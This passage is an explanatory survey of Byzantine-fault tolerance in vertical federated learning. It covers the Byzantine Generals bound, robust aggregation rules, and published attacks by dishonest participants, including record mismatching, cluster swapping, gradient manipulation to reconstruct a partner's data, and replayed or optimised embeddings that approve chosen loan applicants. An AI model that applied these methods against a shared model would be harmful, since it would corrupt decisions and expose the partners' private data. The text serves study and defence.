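# Byzantine-robust vertical federated learning and the Byzantine Generals Problem

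## Vertical federated learning and the Byzantine Generals Problem

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. In vertical federated learning (VFL) the participants hold different features of the same people or objects, whereas in horizontal federated learning (HFL) they hold the same features of different ones. Google proposed federated learning in 2016, in its horizontal form, for mobile phones. Each phone trains a model on its owner's typing, and a server merges the results into one next-word predictor. The vertical form developed between companies. WeBank, a bank in Shenzhen, used it with an invoice agency to build risk models of WeBank's business customers, as Liu, Kang and colleagues report in *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022).

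Joint training exposes every participant to the others' messages. A participant may send wrong values because a database column has shifted, because an intruder controls its machines, or because it profits from a wrong prediction. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the agreed procedure in any way, alone or in collusion. The term comes from "The Byzantine Generals Problem", a 1982 paper about generals, some of whom may be traitors.

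Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It has their savings and loan records, and would like to use the stock and securities records that a financial company holds for many of the same people. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues study this pair in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022), and we use it as an example throughout. The bank is the active party because it holds the labels, which are the outcomes of past loans. The company supplies only features, so it is a passive party.

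### One training step

Before training, the two firms have to find the customers they share, and neither wants to hand over its full customer list. Exchanging hashes, which are fixed-length scrambles of each customer ID, doesn't protect the lists, because the receiver can hash every possible ID and recover the whole list, as Yang, Chai and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023). A more standard method uses blind signatures. The company hashes its IDs, masks them with random numbers and sends them to the bank. The bank signs the masked values and its own hashed IDs with a private key and returns both sets. The company removes the random numbers from its signed values and looks for matches among the bank's. It learns which customers the two firms share, and the IDs outside the overlap stay hidden.

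Now both sides can line up their records. Write $M$ for the number of parties (here two) and $N$ for the number of shared customers. Party $m$ holds the features $x_i^{(m)}$ of customer $i$, and the bank also holds the label $y_i$. Each party runs its own bottom model $g_m$, with parameters $\theta_m$, and obtains an embedding, a short vector of numbers that summarises its features:

$$h_i^{(m)} = g_m\big(x_i^{(m)};\theta_m\big).$$

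The parties send their embeddings to a server. Ye, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability*, allow either the active party or a trusted outsider to fill that role; here the bank does. The server feeds all the embeddings into a top model $G$, with parameters $\theta_0$, which outputs the predicted chance of repayment. The bank compares the prediction with the label through a loss function $\ell$, which is large when the prediction is bad. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small:

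$$\min_{\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\Big(G\big(h_i^{(1)},\dots,h_i^{(M)};\theta_0\big),\,y_i\Big).$$

Liu and colleagues add a penalty on large parameters, which changes nothing below.

No party can minimise this alone, because no party sees all of it. So the bank works out how the loss would change if each number in each embedding rose slightly, and sends every party the gradient for its own embedding. The party finishes the calculation locally by the chain rule. With $L$ for the loss on the current batch $B$ of customers,

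$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_m}=\sum_{i\in B}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i^{(m)}}\,\frac{\partial h_i^{(m)}}{\partial \theta_m}.$$

It then moves $\theta_m$ a small step against this gradient, the bank does the same for the top model, and the next batch begins.

In an example with invented numbers, one applicant repaid, so the label is 1. The bank's bottom model outputs 1.0. The company's bottom model multiplies a feature with value 2 by a single weight, $-0.2$, and outputs $-0.4$. The top model adds the two outputs and converts the sum, 0.6, into a probability of about 0.65. The loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is about 0.44, and the gradient for each party's output is the prediction minus the label, about $-0.35$. The company doesn't receive the label, but it multiplies this gradient by its feature value to get about $-0.71$ and, with a step size of 0.1, raises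 its weight from $-0.20$ to about $-0.13$, which moves the prediction towards the right answer.

In a model this small, the gradient is negative exactly when the applicant repaid, so its sign reveals the label. Such leaks are one reason to protect the exchange with cryptography such as homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Encryption hides a message from those who handle it, but it does not ensure that the sender computed the message honestly.

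In practical systems, the top model may be a neural network with its own parameters or a fixed rule such as the sum above. Some systems use decision trees instead of neural networks, and sometimes the active party has labels but no features. In all these designs, prediction, like training, requires every party. When a new applicant arrives, the bank must ask the company for a new embedding. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that the bank therefore cannot simply drop a party it suspects, because that typically means rebuilding the whole system from scratch.

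### The generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents its problem as a story about an army whose divisions surround a city. Some of the generals may be traitors. Each general observes the enemy and sends a view, such as "attack" or "retreat", to all the others by messenger. Every general then applies the same rule, such as a majority vote, to the collected views. The loyal generals should all reach the same plan, and a few traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one.

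A majority vote takes care of the bad plans fairly well. A handful of traitors can swing it only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, and then neither plan was clearly bad. The harder part is making sure that everyone counts the same votes, since a traitor may send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another. Lamport and colleagues therefore narrow the problem to a single general, the commander, who sends an order to the rest, the lieutenants. A solution must meet two "interactive consistency" conditions:

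- **IC1.** Any two loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2.** Whenever the commander is loyal, the loyal lieutenants obey the order that the commander sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no method can guarantee both IC1 and IC2 if the messages are "oral", meaning that the sender fully controls their content. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Under IC2, Lieutenant 1 must attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully passes on "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as in the first case and cannot tell the two cases apart, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must also follow the commander's direct order, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have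 acted differently, which violates IC1.

The general bound follows by a neat reduction. Write $f$ for the number of traitors, and suppose that some method let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ of them. Three generals could then each act out the parts of $f$ of the imagined generals. One real traitor would corrupt at most $f$ parts, the method would cope, and three generals would have beaten one traitor after all. Since they cannot, oral messages require

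$$M > 3f,$$

which means four generals for one traitor and seven for two. Settling for approximate agreement does not help: Lamport and colleagues show that if the lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another, the same bound holds. They also warn readers against informal arguments like the one above, and refer to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper of theirs.

Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he heard to the other two, and each takes the majority of the three values he now holds. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies and one false one. If the commander sends three different values, all three lieutenants end up with the same three values and so make the same decision. For larger $f$, the relaying repeats in layers, and the number of messages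 grows steeply.

The problem is easier to solve if generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message unnoticed. A lieutenant then cannot misreport what the commander said. If the commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the lieutenants discover this when they compare their orders, and they can apply the same fixed rule to the pair. Three generals can now reach agreement despite one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues give a method that works for any number of traitors.

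All of this secures agreement, but the agreed value may still be false. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty radar sending wrong data to a missile-defence system, where a solution can at best make every processor use the same wrong data. For an important input, they advise installing several radars. In the loan example, a signature on the company's embedding would prove who sent it, but not that it reflects the applicant's portfolio. Qiu and colleagues make the same point about VFL, where enough loyal participants can guarantee a consensus without guaranteeing that it is correct.

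Two-party VFL has also been compared to the Two Generals Paradox, because the server cannot tell which of the two parties is lying. This comparison is weaker, since the paradox involves two loyal generals whose messengers may never arrive, whereas the VFL server receives messages that may be false.

The army and the bank also differ in structure. In basic VFL, the company sends each embedding to only one receiver. Nobody else holds a copy that could differ, so IC1 is almost trivial to satisfy. IC1 matters again when several machines share the server's job, which is the setting for consensus protocols such as PBFT.

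### Crash faults and Byzantine faults

A crash fault, in which a machine may stop responding but never sends a wrong answer, is easier to handle than a Byzantine fault. The receiver can wait a set time and then treat the message as missing, provided that delays have a known limit and the clocks roughly agree. If the financial company's server goes down, the bank notices within seconds that it is missing information about the applicant.

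A Byzantine company can return an embedding on time, in the right format and for the right customer, but with the wrong numbers. A crash is a special case of Byzantine behaviour, because a Byzantine party may also choose to send nothing, so a defence against arbitrary behaviour must also cover crashes. A defence designed only for crashes, such as a time-out, does not stop false data. Checking for extreme values does not catch all false data either. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few machines can do significant harm by sending moderate values, which are hard to detect.

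### Robust aggregation in horizontal learning

Machine-learning researchers came to the Byzantine Generals Problem late. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), an overview, still described its bearing on their field as a recent subject of study. They began with horizontal federated learning and the closely related case of one company spreading a training job over many machines. In both, a server sends the current model to every worker. Each worker computes a gradient for the whole model on its own samples and returns it, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model.

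The classical remedy for faulty machines is to replicate the computation and have the copies agree. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, argued that this is poorly suited to machine learning. If all workers must process the same data, each repeats the heavy computation, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. If they merely agree on whose update to use, their agreement does not verify that the update came from real data. Blanchard and colleagues therefore assumed a reliable server and asked how it should combine the workers' answers. This assumption removes the half of the generals' problem concerned with conflicting copies of a message and leaves the half concerned with robust voting.

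Averaging fails at once. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one Byzantine worker can dictate the result of any weighted sum in which its own weight is not zero. The proof is one line of algebra. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ and the attacker, worker $M$, wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$V_M=\frac{1}{\lambda_M}\Big(U-\sum_{i<M}\lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

and everybody else's contribution cancels.

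Suppose four parties estimate the same number. Three honest parties report 9, 10 and 11, and a Byzantine party reports 100. The mean is 32.5, while the median, which for four values is the average of the middle two, is 10.5. If the Byzantine party reports a million instead, the mean rises above 250,000 but the median stays at 10.5. No report from the Byzantine party can push the median outside the range from 9.5 to 10.5.

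Model updates are vectors, so the rules need a version for vectors. Yin and colleagues take the median separately in each coordinate. Their other rule, the trimmed mean, discards a set share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. With four parties and one value cut from each end, the trimmed mean equals the median because both average the middle two values.

Krum, the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, scores each whole vector by the sum of squared distances to its $M-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the vector with the lowest score. If a fifth party reporting 13 joins the example and $f=1$, each value is scored against its two nearest neighbours. The value 10 scores $1+1=2$, 9 and 11 each score 5, 13 scores 13, and 100 scores more than 15,000, so Krum returns 10. Krum's proof requires $M>2f+2$, so its guarantee against one Byzantine party needs at least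 five parties in total.

Any rule requires fewer than half of the parties to be dishonest, or $M>2f$ for $M$ parties of which $f$ are dishonest. If two parties report 10 and two report 100, the numbers don't show which pair is honest. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) gave an early method that comes arbitrarily close to this limit. The generals needed $M>3f$, and the requirement is weaker here because the server is trusted.

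Below the limit, the damage depends on how far the honest parties disagree among themselves. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure it by a robustness coefficient. For a rule $F$, with $S$ standing for the honest inputs and $\bar{x}_S$ for their mean, it is the worst case of

$$\frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_M)-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}$$

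over all possible inputs and all choices of $M-f$ honest parties. The numerator is the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the spread of the honest answers. In the four-party example the median misses the honest mean by 0.5, the honest variance is two thirds, and the ratio is 0.375. No rule can have a worst case below $f/(M-2f)$, which is 0.5 for one liar in four and grows rapidly as the liars approach half. The same paper gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several low-scoring vectors where Krum keeps one, and practitioners had preferred it for years without a guarantee.

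More data helps, up to a point. Suppose that each of the $M$ parties holds $s$ samples, all drawn from one distribution, and that a share $\alpha=f/M$ of the parties is Byzantine. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, Yin and colleagues show that no algorithm can push the error below the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\right),$$

and that gradient descent with the trimmed mean reaches this rate. The median reaches it too if each party has enough samples. Recruiting more parties shrinks the second term only. The first remains for as long as the same share of them lies.

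These guarantees weaken in small federations, and VFL usually joins only a handful of organisations. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on medical data from groups of four and six participants, mostly hospitals and clinical centres. With one attacker, four hospitals are too few to meet Krum's size condition, and the trimmed mean is the same as the median. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, had four simulated airlines train a model of engine wear. When two of the four colluded, the median and the trimmed mean did as badly as plain averaging. This is expected, because if the honest airlines report 9 and 10 and the colluders both report 100, the mean is 54.75 and the median is 55.

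Krum withstood the colluders in that experiment, but the federation was too small for Krum's proof to apply, and it would be unwise to rely on the result. For example, if the values are 9, 10, 100 and 100 and $f=1$, Krum scores each value by its distance to its single nearest neighbour. The two identical false values are at distance zero from each other, so Krum picks 100.

Malkani also improves how the damage from an attack is measured. When a large hospital turns Byzantine, the model is harmed both by the attack and by the loss of the hospital's honest data. To separate the two effects, Malkani retrained every model without the attacker. In the four-hospital heart-disease group, leaving out Cleveland, which holds 41% of the training data, lowered the median rule's accuracy by 19.1 points. Cleveland's attack then raised accuracy by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, so the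 total drop alone would have wrongly suggested that the defence had failed. A large participant can also defeat a rule outright. In a group of six skin-cancer centres, one held 53.4% of the images, so a median weighted by sample count copied that centre's update whole. When that centre attacked, the attack alone caused a 25.1-point drop.

These rules all assume that the honest parties are estimating the same quantity. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest gradients scatter around one true gradient. The bound of Bareilles and colleagues scales with the spread of the honest answers, and *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) likewise ties the unavoidable error to both the Byzantine share and the differences between honest participants. The assumption is at least roughly right in HFL, because the thousandth number in every hospital's update refers to the same weight in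 the same model. It therefore makes sense to ask which hospital's update is an outlier.

The bank and the financial company report estimates of different quantities. The third number in the bank's embedding may track missed payments, while the third number in the company's tracks how often the applicant trades shares. The training step does not require the two numbers to correspond, and the embeddings need not have the same length. A median across them is therefore meaningless, even when both parties are honest, and a majority vote does not work because the parties are not answering the same question. An embedding unlike all the others may also be the most useful one, since the bank sought a partner to get information missing from its own records.

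## Where a participant can corrupt training, and experiments that lower accuracy

Each party reports on features that no other party holds, so the server has little to check a party's messages against. How much damage a Byzantine party can do depends on where in the training step it intervenes.

### Customer lists and embeddings

The financial company can corrupt training before it begins, when it and the bank match their records. Private matching compares only identifiers, so the bank can't see the company's records. The company can therefore attach one customer's portfolio to another customer's ID, and the bank will train on pairs of records that belong to different people. The resulting model is worse, so the bank makes worse decisions about applicants.

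Honest companies mismatch records too. *A Coupled Design of Exploiting Record Similarity for Practical Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) reports that only 27.3% of the record-linkage applications at the German Record Linkage Center matched records on exact identifiers, while the rest relied on fuzzy ones such as addresses. *Entity Augmentation for Efficient Classification of Vertically Partitioned Data with Limited Overlap* (Amalanshu et al., 2024) warns that training on mismatched records degrades the model. The damage is limited for linear models. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (2017) proves that, under some assumptions, wrong matches do not change the classification of samples far from the decision boundary, and a small number of them barely affects generalisation. A follow-up, *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated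 Resolution* (2018), traces essentially all of the damage to a small set of quantities computed from the mistakes. These results are reassuring about accidental mismatches, but a Byzantine party can choose the most damaging mistakes and make as many as it likes.

During training, the company can flip its feature values, alter its bottom model or make up its embeddings. In each case, the bank receives a list of numbers that no human can interpret. The bank can check whether the numbers are unusually large, whether they resemble earlier ones and whether the loss is falling, but it can't compare them with the features they should have come from.

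A participant that falsifies its embeddings consistently does little harm. If the company reversed the sign of every embedding from the first batch to the last prediction, the top model would learn the reversed signs and predict just as well. *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020) treats this as an obstacle for attackers, because the active party learns to map a false embedding to the true label. To get around it, the paper suggests that the attacker send random vectors for the chosen samples during training and the false embeddings only at prediction.

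Sending pure noise throughout is not very damaging either. The top model should learn to ignore the company, and accuracy should fall to roughly what it would be without the company. To push accuracy lower than that, an attacker has to send useful embeddings until the bank relies on them, and then change what they encode.

Encrypting the exchange can give a participant another way to corrupt training. In secure multi-party computation, participants compute jointly on data that stays hidden from each of them. Many of these protocols are only passively secure, meaning they protect the data only if everyone follows the instructions. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes how a participant can tamper with comparisons and activation functions inside the hidden computation, at no risk of discovery, and so corrupt the model, make it unfair or extract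 training data. Defenders of passively secure protocols had considered them sufficient, partly because the errors a cheating participant can introduce are hard to turn into a useful attack. The paper's experiments simulated the attacks on unencrypted data.

The company can also answer late or not at all. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists deliberate delay and dropout among the attacks open to insiders. A delay alone may be enough when the bank must approve or decline a card payment within a strict time limit. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of payment decision as an example of VFL.

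A party that stops sending data does harm even when the bank notices. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (2024) tested four parties on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with parties' data missing at random. The accuracy of standard VFL fell as low as 10.9%, about the same as guessing, while a model built to tolerate gaps kept 79.4% in the same setting. A Byzantine party could instead go silent only for the applicants it knows most about.

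### The active party's labels and gradients

The bank could also cheat, since it controls the labels and the gradients. If it trains on false labels, it harms both its own model and the applicants. The company can't check the labels and, as Zhao and colleagues stress, may not even know what the model predicts. But a bank that only wants to change a prediction doesn't need to corrupt training. *HASSLE* (2025) calls changing the output trivial for an active party and therefore assumes that attackers who target the output are passive parties.

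Studies of a malicious active party mostly concern a different harm, the theft of the passive parties' features. The company updates its bottom model with whatever gradients it receives, so the bank can train that model for its own purposes. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020) demonstrated this for split learning, the special case in which a single client holds all the features. The server uses its own data to train an encoder and a decoder that reverses it. It also trains a discriminator network to distinguish the client's embeddings from the encoder's, and sends the client gradients that make the two harder to distinguish. Once they are similar enough, the server's decoder can reconstruct the client's private data from its embeddings. As *SplitGuard* (2021) points out, this works only if the server's data resembles the client's.

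*Active Gradient Manipulation for Privacy Breaching in Vertical Federated Learning* (Jeter, Vu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to VFL. In one attack, the bank already knows the company's features for some training samples. It measures how badly a decoder reconstructs them from the embeddings and sends the company the gradient of that error. The company then unwittingly trains its bottom model to produce embeddings that reveal more of its data. A second attack requires only knowledge of how the features are distributed. On US census records with 68 features, an attacker who knew 14 of them recovered the other 54 with almost 96% accuracy. However, the paper converted the features into 396 yes-or-no columns, and if the accuracy counts those columns, answering "no" everywhere would already score roughly 80%.

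Jeter and colleagues argue that the company has no clear means of noticing, because it knows neither the top model nor the bank's bottom model. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *URVFL*, tested two possible checks:

- **SplitGuard** slips in batches with random labels. In honest training, their gradients should differ clearly from those of ordinary batches.
- **Gradient Scrutinizer** compares the gradients of samples with the same label and with different labels. In honest training, the gradients should lie further apart when the labels differ.

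The older attacks compute false gradients without using the labels, which makes them detectable. On credit data, SplitGuard stopped training early enough to raise the reconstruction error of the *Unleashing the Tiger* attack from 0.50 to 0.79. Yao and colleagues then designed an attack that evaded both checks. Its discriminator must also sort the embeddings by class, so its gradients depend on the labels much as honest gradients do.

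The attack's error on the credit data was 0.42. Yao and colleagues had scaled the features to a variance of 1, so guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The attacker therefore recovered much of the private information, but far from all of it. On a second table, of internet-of-things data, the best attack had an error of 1.33, which was lower than that of the rival attacks but no better than guessing the average.

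These tests favour the defender because both checks rely on labels, which a passive party in VFL does not have. A real company would therefore struggle to catch even the older attacks. Yao and colleagues also helped the attacker by giving it complete, labelled samples amounting to a tenth of the training set.

### Swapping clusters

A passive party that wants to lower accuracy must do so without the labels. *Breaking Cross-View Associations* (Tasneem, 2026) describes how such a party can make the server rely on a false pattern during training and then break that pattern at prediction time.

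The attacker first trains an encoder on its own features, using a small set of labelled samples and SimCLR, a method that learns by matching altered copies of the same sample. It then groups its samples into clusters, which ideally match the classes. Whenever the server asks for a sample's embedding during training, the attacker sends one from the cluster farthest from that sample's own. At prediction time, it sends the correct embedding.

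As an invented example, suppose the financial company outputs $+1$ for customers who look safe and $-1$ for customers who look risky. The top model multiplies this output by a weight and adds the bank's own output. In honest training, the weight might settle at $+2$. If the company swaps the two values during training, the weight settles at $-2$. The training loss is the same either way, so the bank notices nothing. After training, the company truthfully sends $+1$ for a safe applicant, and the bank's own output is 1. The honestly trained model computes $1+2=3$, a repayment probability of 95%, while the corrupted model computes $1-2=-1$, a probability of 27%.

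At that stage the company is sending correct data, so an audit of its live embeddings would find nothing wrong. In Tasneem's version the swap is messier than in this example, because the attacker draws a random member of the other cluster and because two clusters may share the same most distant neighbour.

Tasneem ran the attack with two parties. Accuracy came to 42.3% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 45.7% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and 65.6% on UCI-HAR, a table of activity data. The choice of swap made a large difference on MNIST:

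| What the attacker swaps in training | MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual samples, at random | 88.71% |
| Clusters, in rotation | 75.99% |
| Clusters, at random | 71.69% |
| Each cluster with the most distant one | 46.04% |

Random swaps between samples amount to careless record matching, and they did by far the least damage. If the attacker swapped all its samples this way, its embeddings carried almost no information about the labels, and 88.71% would be a fair estimate of the accuracy without that party. The systematic swap would then have lowered accuracy by over 40 points more than removing the attacker's features would. Tasneem does not state what share of the samples the attacker swapped, so this reading is tentative.

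Detection largely failed. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal embeddings and flags those it reproduces badly, caught 0.4% of the attack on MNIST, 1.5% on FashionMNIST and 0.7% on UCI-HAR. These low rates are plausible because every swapped embedding is a real embedding of another sample. The 0% detection rate listed for gradient clipping means little, since clipping limits the size of gradients and isn't designed to identify attackers. The set-up also mentions a third defence, monitoring how well embeddings can be reconstructed, but the results do not list it separately.

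The attack's effect depends heavily on how many labels the attacker has. Labels for 0.5% of the samples let the attacker reduce MNIST accuracy to 78.2%, and labels for 10% reduced it to 31.1%. A passive party might infer some labels from the gradients, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that this works reliably. They found that gradients separate the classes only early in training, whereas embeddings do so only after the bottom model has learned something useful. Their criticism, which concerns backdoors, applies equally here. An attacker also needs some of these labels early, because it has to start swapping while the top model is still learning.

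Tasneem's three-page study gives the MNIST accuracy under the main attack as 42.3% in one table and 46.04% in the other, without explaining the difference. The results may vary between runs, or the runs may have used different shares of labels, but Tasneem reports neither the variation nor the shares. The tables also omit the clean accuracy and the accuracy without the party. Another two-party experiment on MNIST, in *A GAN-based data poisoning framework against anomaly detection in vertical federated learning* (Chen, Zan and colleagues, 2024), reached an F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy, with a maximum of 1) of 0.97 without an attack. The clean accuracy in Tasneem's experiment was probably also above 90%.

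Nobody yet knows how well cluster swapping works with more parties, and Tasneem leaves tests with 4, 8 and 16 to future work. The attack would probably weaken. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) argues that as parties are added, each holds fewer features, and the top model does more of the linking of features to labels while the bottom models do less. An attacker with few features would form poorer clusters and control a smaller part of the top model's input.

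### Other attacks on accuracy

Untargeted attacks on VFL training are still rare in the literature. In an earlier one, P-GAN, by Chen and colleagues, the attacker slightly alters its features instead of swapping embeddings. The attacker adds a classification layer to its own bottom model and trains it with a few known labels to stand in for the top model. It then trains a second network to produce small changes that make the stand-in fail, while a discriminator keeps the altered data looking normal. When the attacker held half the features and poisoned 20% of its training samples, the F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.82 on MNIST, from 0.95 to 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.72 to 0.60 on CIFAR-100. The damage grew with the attacker's share of the features.

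Chen and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their claim that the attack is practical because 160 known labels are enough for a useful stand-in. They report that with 10 known labels, the stand-in classified 42.5% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. But ten labels cover at most ten of the hundred classes, which limits accuracy to about 10%. Either the figure is wrong or they counted labels per class, in which case "160" means 16,000 labels, more than a quarter of the training data.

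Huang and colleagues reverse Tasneem's order. Their passive party trains honestly and falsifies its embeddings only at prediction, so the model itself stays intact. It too builds a stand-in for the top model, using 10% of the training labels. With its help, the attacker prepares one fixed change to its features and one altered copy of its bottom model, chosen to cause errors while keeping the embeddings close to the honest ones. With every prediction under attack, accuracy fell by 34.49 points on average:

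| Dataset | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Credit-card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

Huang and colleagues do not report the accuracy without the attacking party either. But on the fraud data, the attack must have lowered accuracy below that level, because the task has two classes and a bank that ignored its partner and guessed at random would be right half the time.

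When half of the embeddings were falsified, three existing detectors caught 29% of the false ones on average, and only about 53% of their alarms were correct. Huang and colleagues expect attacks during training to be easier to catch, because the attacker has to falsify data for a long time, which shifts the statistics of the embeddings. Tasneem's results suggest otherwise for an attacker that sends real embeddings in the wrong places.

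Most of these experiments cut image or tabular datasets into two parts and treat the parts as two organisations. *MARS-VFL* notes that few real vertically split datasets are public, for privacy reasons. Results depend heavily on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues tested nine backdoor attacks, which are meant to produce a prediction the attacker chooses without lowering ordinary accuracy, on CIFAR-10 and five more realistic datasets. On CIFAR-10, no attack lowered ordinary accuracy by more than five points. On KUHAR, a table with 18 classes whose features are split between two parties, an attack called VILLAIN cut accuracy from 62.93% to 12.43% but produced the attacker's chosen prediction in only 0.04% of attempts. On Vehicle and NUSWIDE, two of the other realistic datasets, none of the nine attacks lowered accuracy by even half a point.

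## Experiments in which one participant controls chosen predictions

An attack that lowers accuracy for every applicant will eventually lead the bank to investigate. A financial company that sells loan approvals would rather keep the model accurate and change the result only for customers who pay. Qiu and colleagues give their attacker this motive. They treat the threat as a Byzantine Generals Problem, although the generals have one vote each and a party's influence in VFL depends on how heavily the trained top model relies on its embeddings. They therefore measure how much influence a single passive party needs to control a prediction.

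### Replayed and generated embeddings

In the replay attack, the company looks for customers for whom the model predicts repayment with high confidence and stores their embeddings. When a paying customer applies for a loan, the company sends the bank one of the stored embeddings instead of the customer's own. The embedding is genuine but belongs to someone else, so a check for fake data may miss it.

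The generation attack builds an embedding that can favour the target class more strongly than a real customer's does. Write $v$ for the false embedding, $t$ for the target class and $F_c(v)$ for the probability that the whole model gives to class $c$ when the company sends $v$. The company tries to minimise

$$J(v)=\max_{c\neq t}F_c(v)-F_t(v),$$

which falls below zero as soon as the target class wins. It can't compute the gradient of $J$, because it sees neither the top model nor the bank's embedding. But it can estimate the gradient from predictions, by nudging the $j$th number of $v$ up and then down by a small amount $h$:

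$$g_j\approx\frac{J(v+he_j)-J(v-he_j)}{2h},$$

where $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The company subtracts $g_j$ from the $j$th number, picks another position and another customer at random, and repeats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's embedding is a single number $v$ and that the bank's own records count against the applicant. The model converts a score of $-1+2v$ into a probability of repayment, which is 27% at $v=0$. The company asks for two predictions, at $v=0.01$ and $v=-0.01$, and finds that $J$ is 0.4542 and 0.4699 respectively. The slope of $J$ is about $-0.79$, so the company moves $v$ to 0.79, which raises the probability to 64% and turns the refusal into an approval.

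The embeddings in the experiments have 16 numbers, and Qiu and colleagues allow 300 iterations, or 600 predictions. A bank won't let one person apply 600 times, so the company has to prepare in advance. It optimises a single embedding over several customers for whom the model predicts default with high confidence, and later sends it for any such customer.

Neither attack requires the company to cheat during training. But if its features have little influence on the predictions, it can add a poisoning phase, in which it adds the same pattern of random noise to the embeddings of some customers who repaid. The top model learns to connect the pattern with repayment and becomes more sensitive to it. The generation attack then starts its search from the pattern instead of from zero. Qiu and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the target class, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, and started halfway through training.

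When the attacker never sees the model's probabilities, Qiu and colleagues give it the true labels of 1% of the training samples. The attacker then trains a stand-in for the top model on its own embeddings and optimises the false embedding against the stand-in.

### How much of the data the attacker needs

The eight datasets cover Taiwanese company bankruptcies, advert clicks, film reviews, Android apps, facial expressions and three standard image collections. In most runs, Qiu and colleagues split the features between two parties and gave the attacker 10% to 90% of them.

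When the attacker trained honestly, the generation attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time on three two-class tasks (bankruptcies, advert clicks and film reviews), provided the attacker held more than 30% of the features. The attacker needed more than half of each image on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 90% of each image to reach 99% success on facial expressions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that images are harder to attack because cutting one in two leaves the attacker with fragments of objects, whereas splitting a table leaves every column whole. They also note that the facial-expression model was only about 60% accurate, so it often gave wrong answers even on true data.

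When the attacker held half of each CIFAR-10 image, poisoning raised the success rate of the generation attack from almost 60% to over 90%, and that of the replay attack from 30% to 47%. With only 10% of the features, the attacker reached nearly 90% on one two-class task and over 99% on the bankruptcy data. The bankruptcy figure may be too high because Qiu and colleagues balanced the classes by oversampling before they split the data into training and test sets. This probably put copies of the same companies in both sets, in which case some of the attacker's targets were companies it had already prepared for.

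The CIFAR-10 results depend on the choice of classes. In the main experiments, the attacker tries to make the model classify airplanes as automobiles. This worked 56.74% of the time in a test where the attacker held 30% of each image. Across all 90 pairs of classes in the same test, the average success rate was only about 21%, ranging from 0.01% for horse to automobile to 87.23% for horse to deer. Only nine pairs had a higher success rate than airplane to automobile. A loan decision has two classes, so the company would not face this problem.

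Adding parties helped the attacker. Qiu and colleagues kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and gave each new party another 10%, taken from the party with the labels, whose share fell from 90% with two parties to 10% with ten. Every party sends 16 numbers however many features it has, so the attacker's part of the top model's input fell from a half to a tenth. The attacker probably did better despite this because no honest party still had enough features to counteract it.

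A few informative features can help an attacker more than many weak ones. On the Android data, one party held a table of each app's permissions and the other held a text description. The replay attack succeeded every time for an attacker with the table, but only 22.05% of the time for one with the text. The generation attack succeeded 100% of the time whichever party attacked.

Attackers who couldn't see the probabilities did worse, but their attacks still worked when they held more than half of the features, or 30% on two-class tasks. With 30% of the bankruptcy features, 200 predictions were enough to bring the success rate to almost 100%, while on CIFAR-10 the attack kept improving up to about 1,000 predictions.

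### Where normalisation and dropout fail

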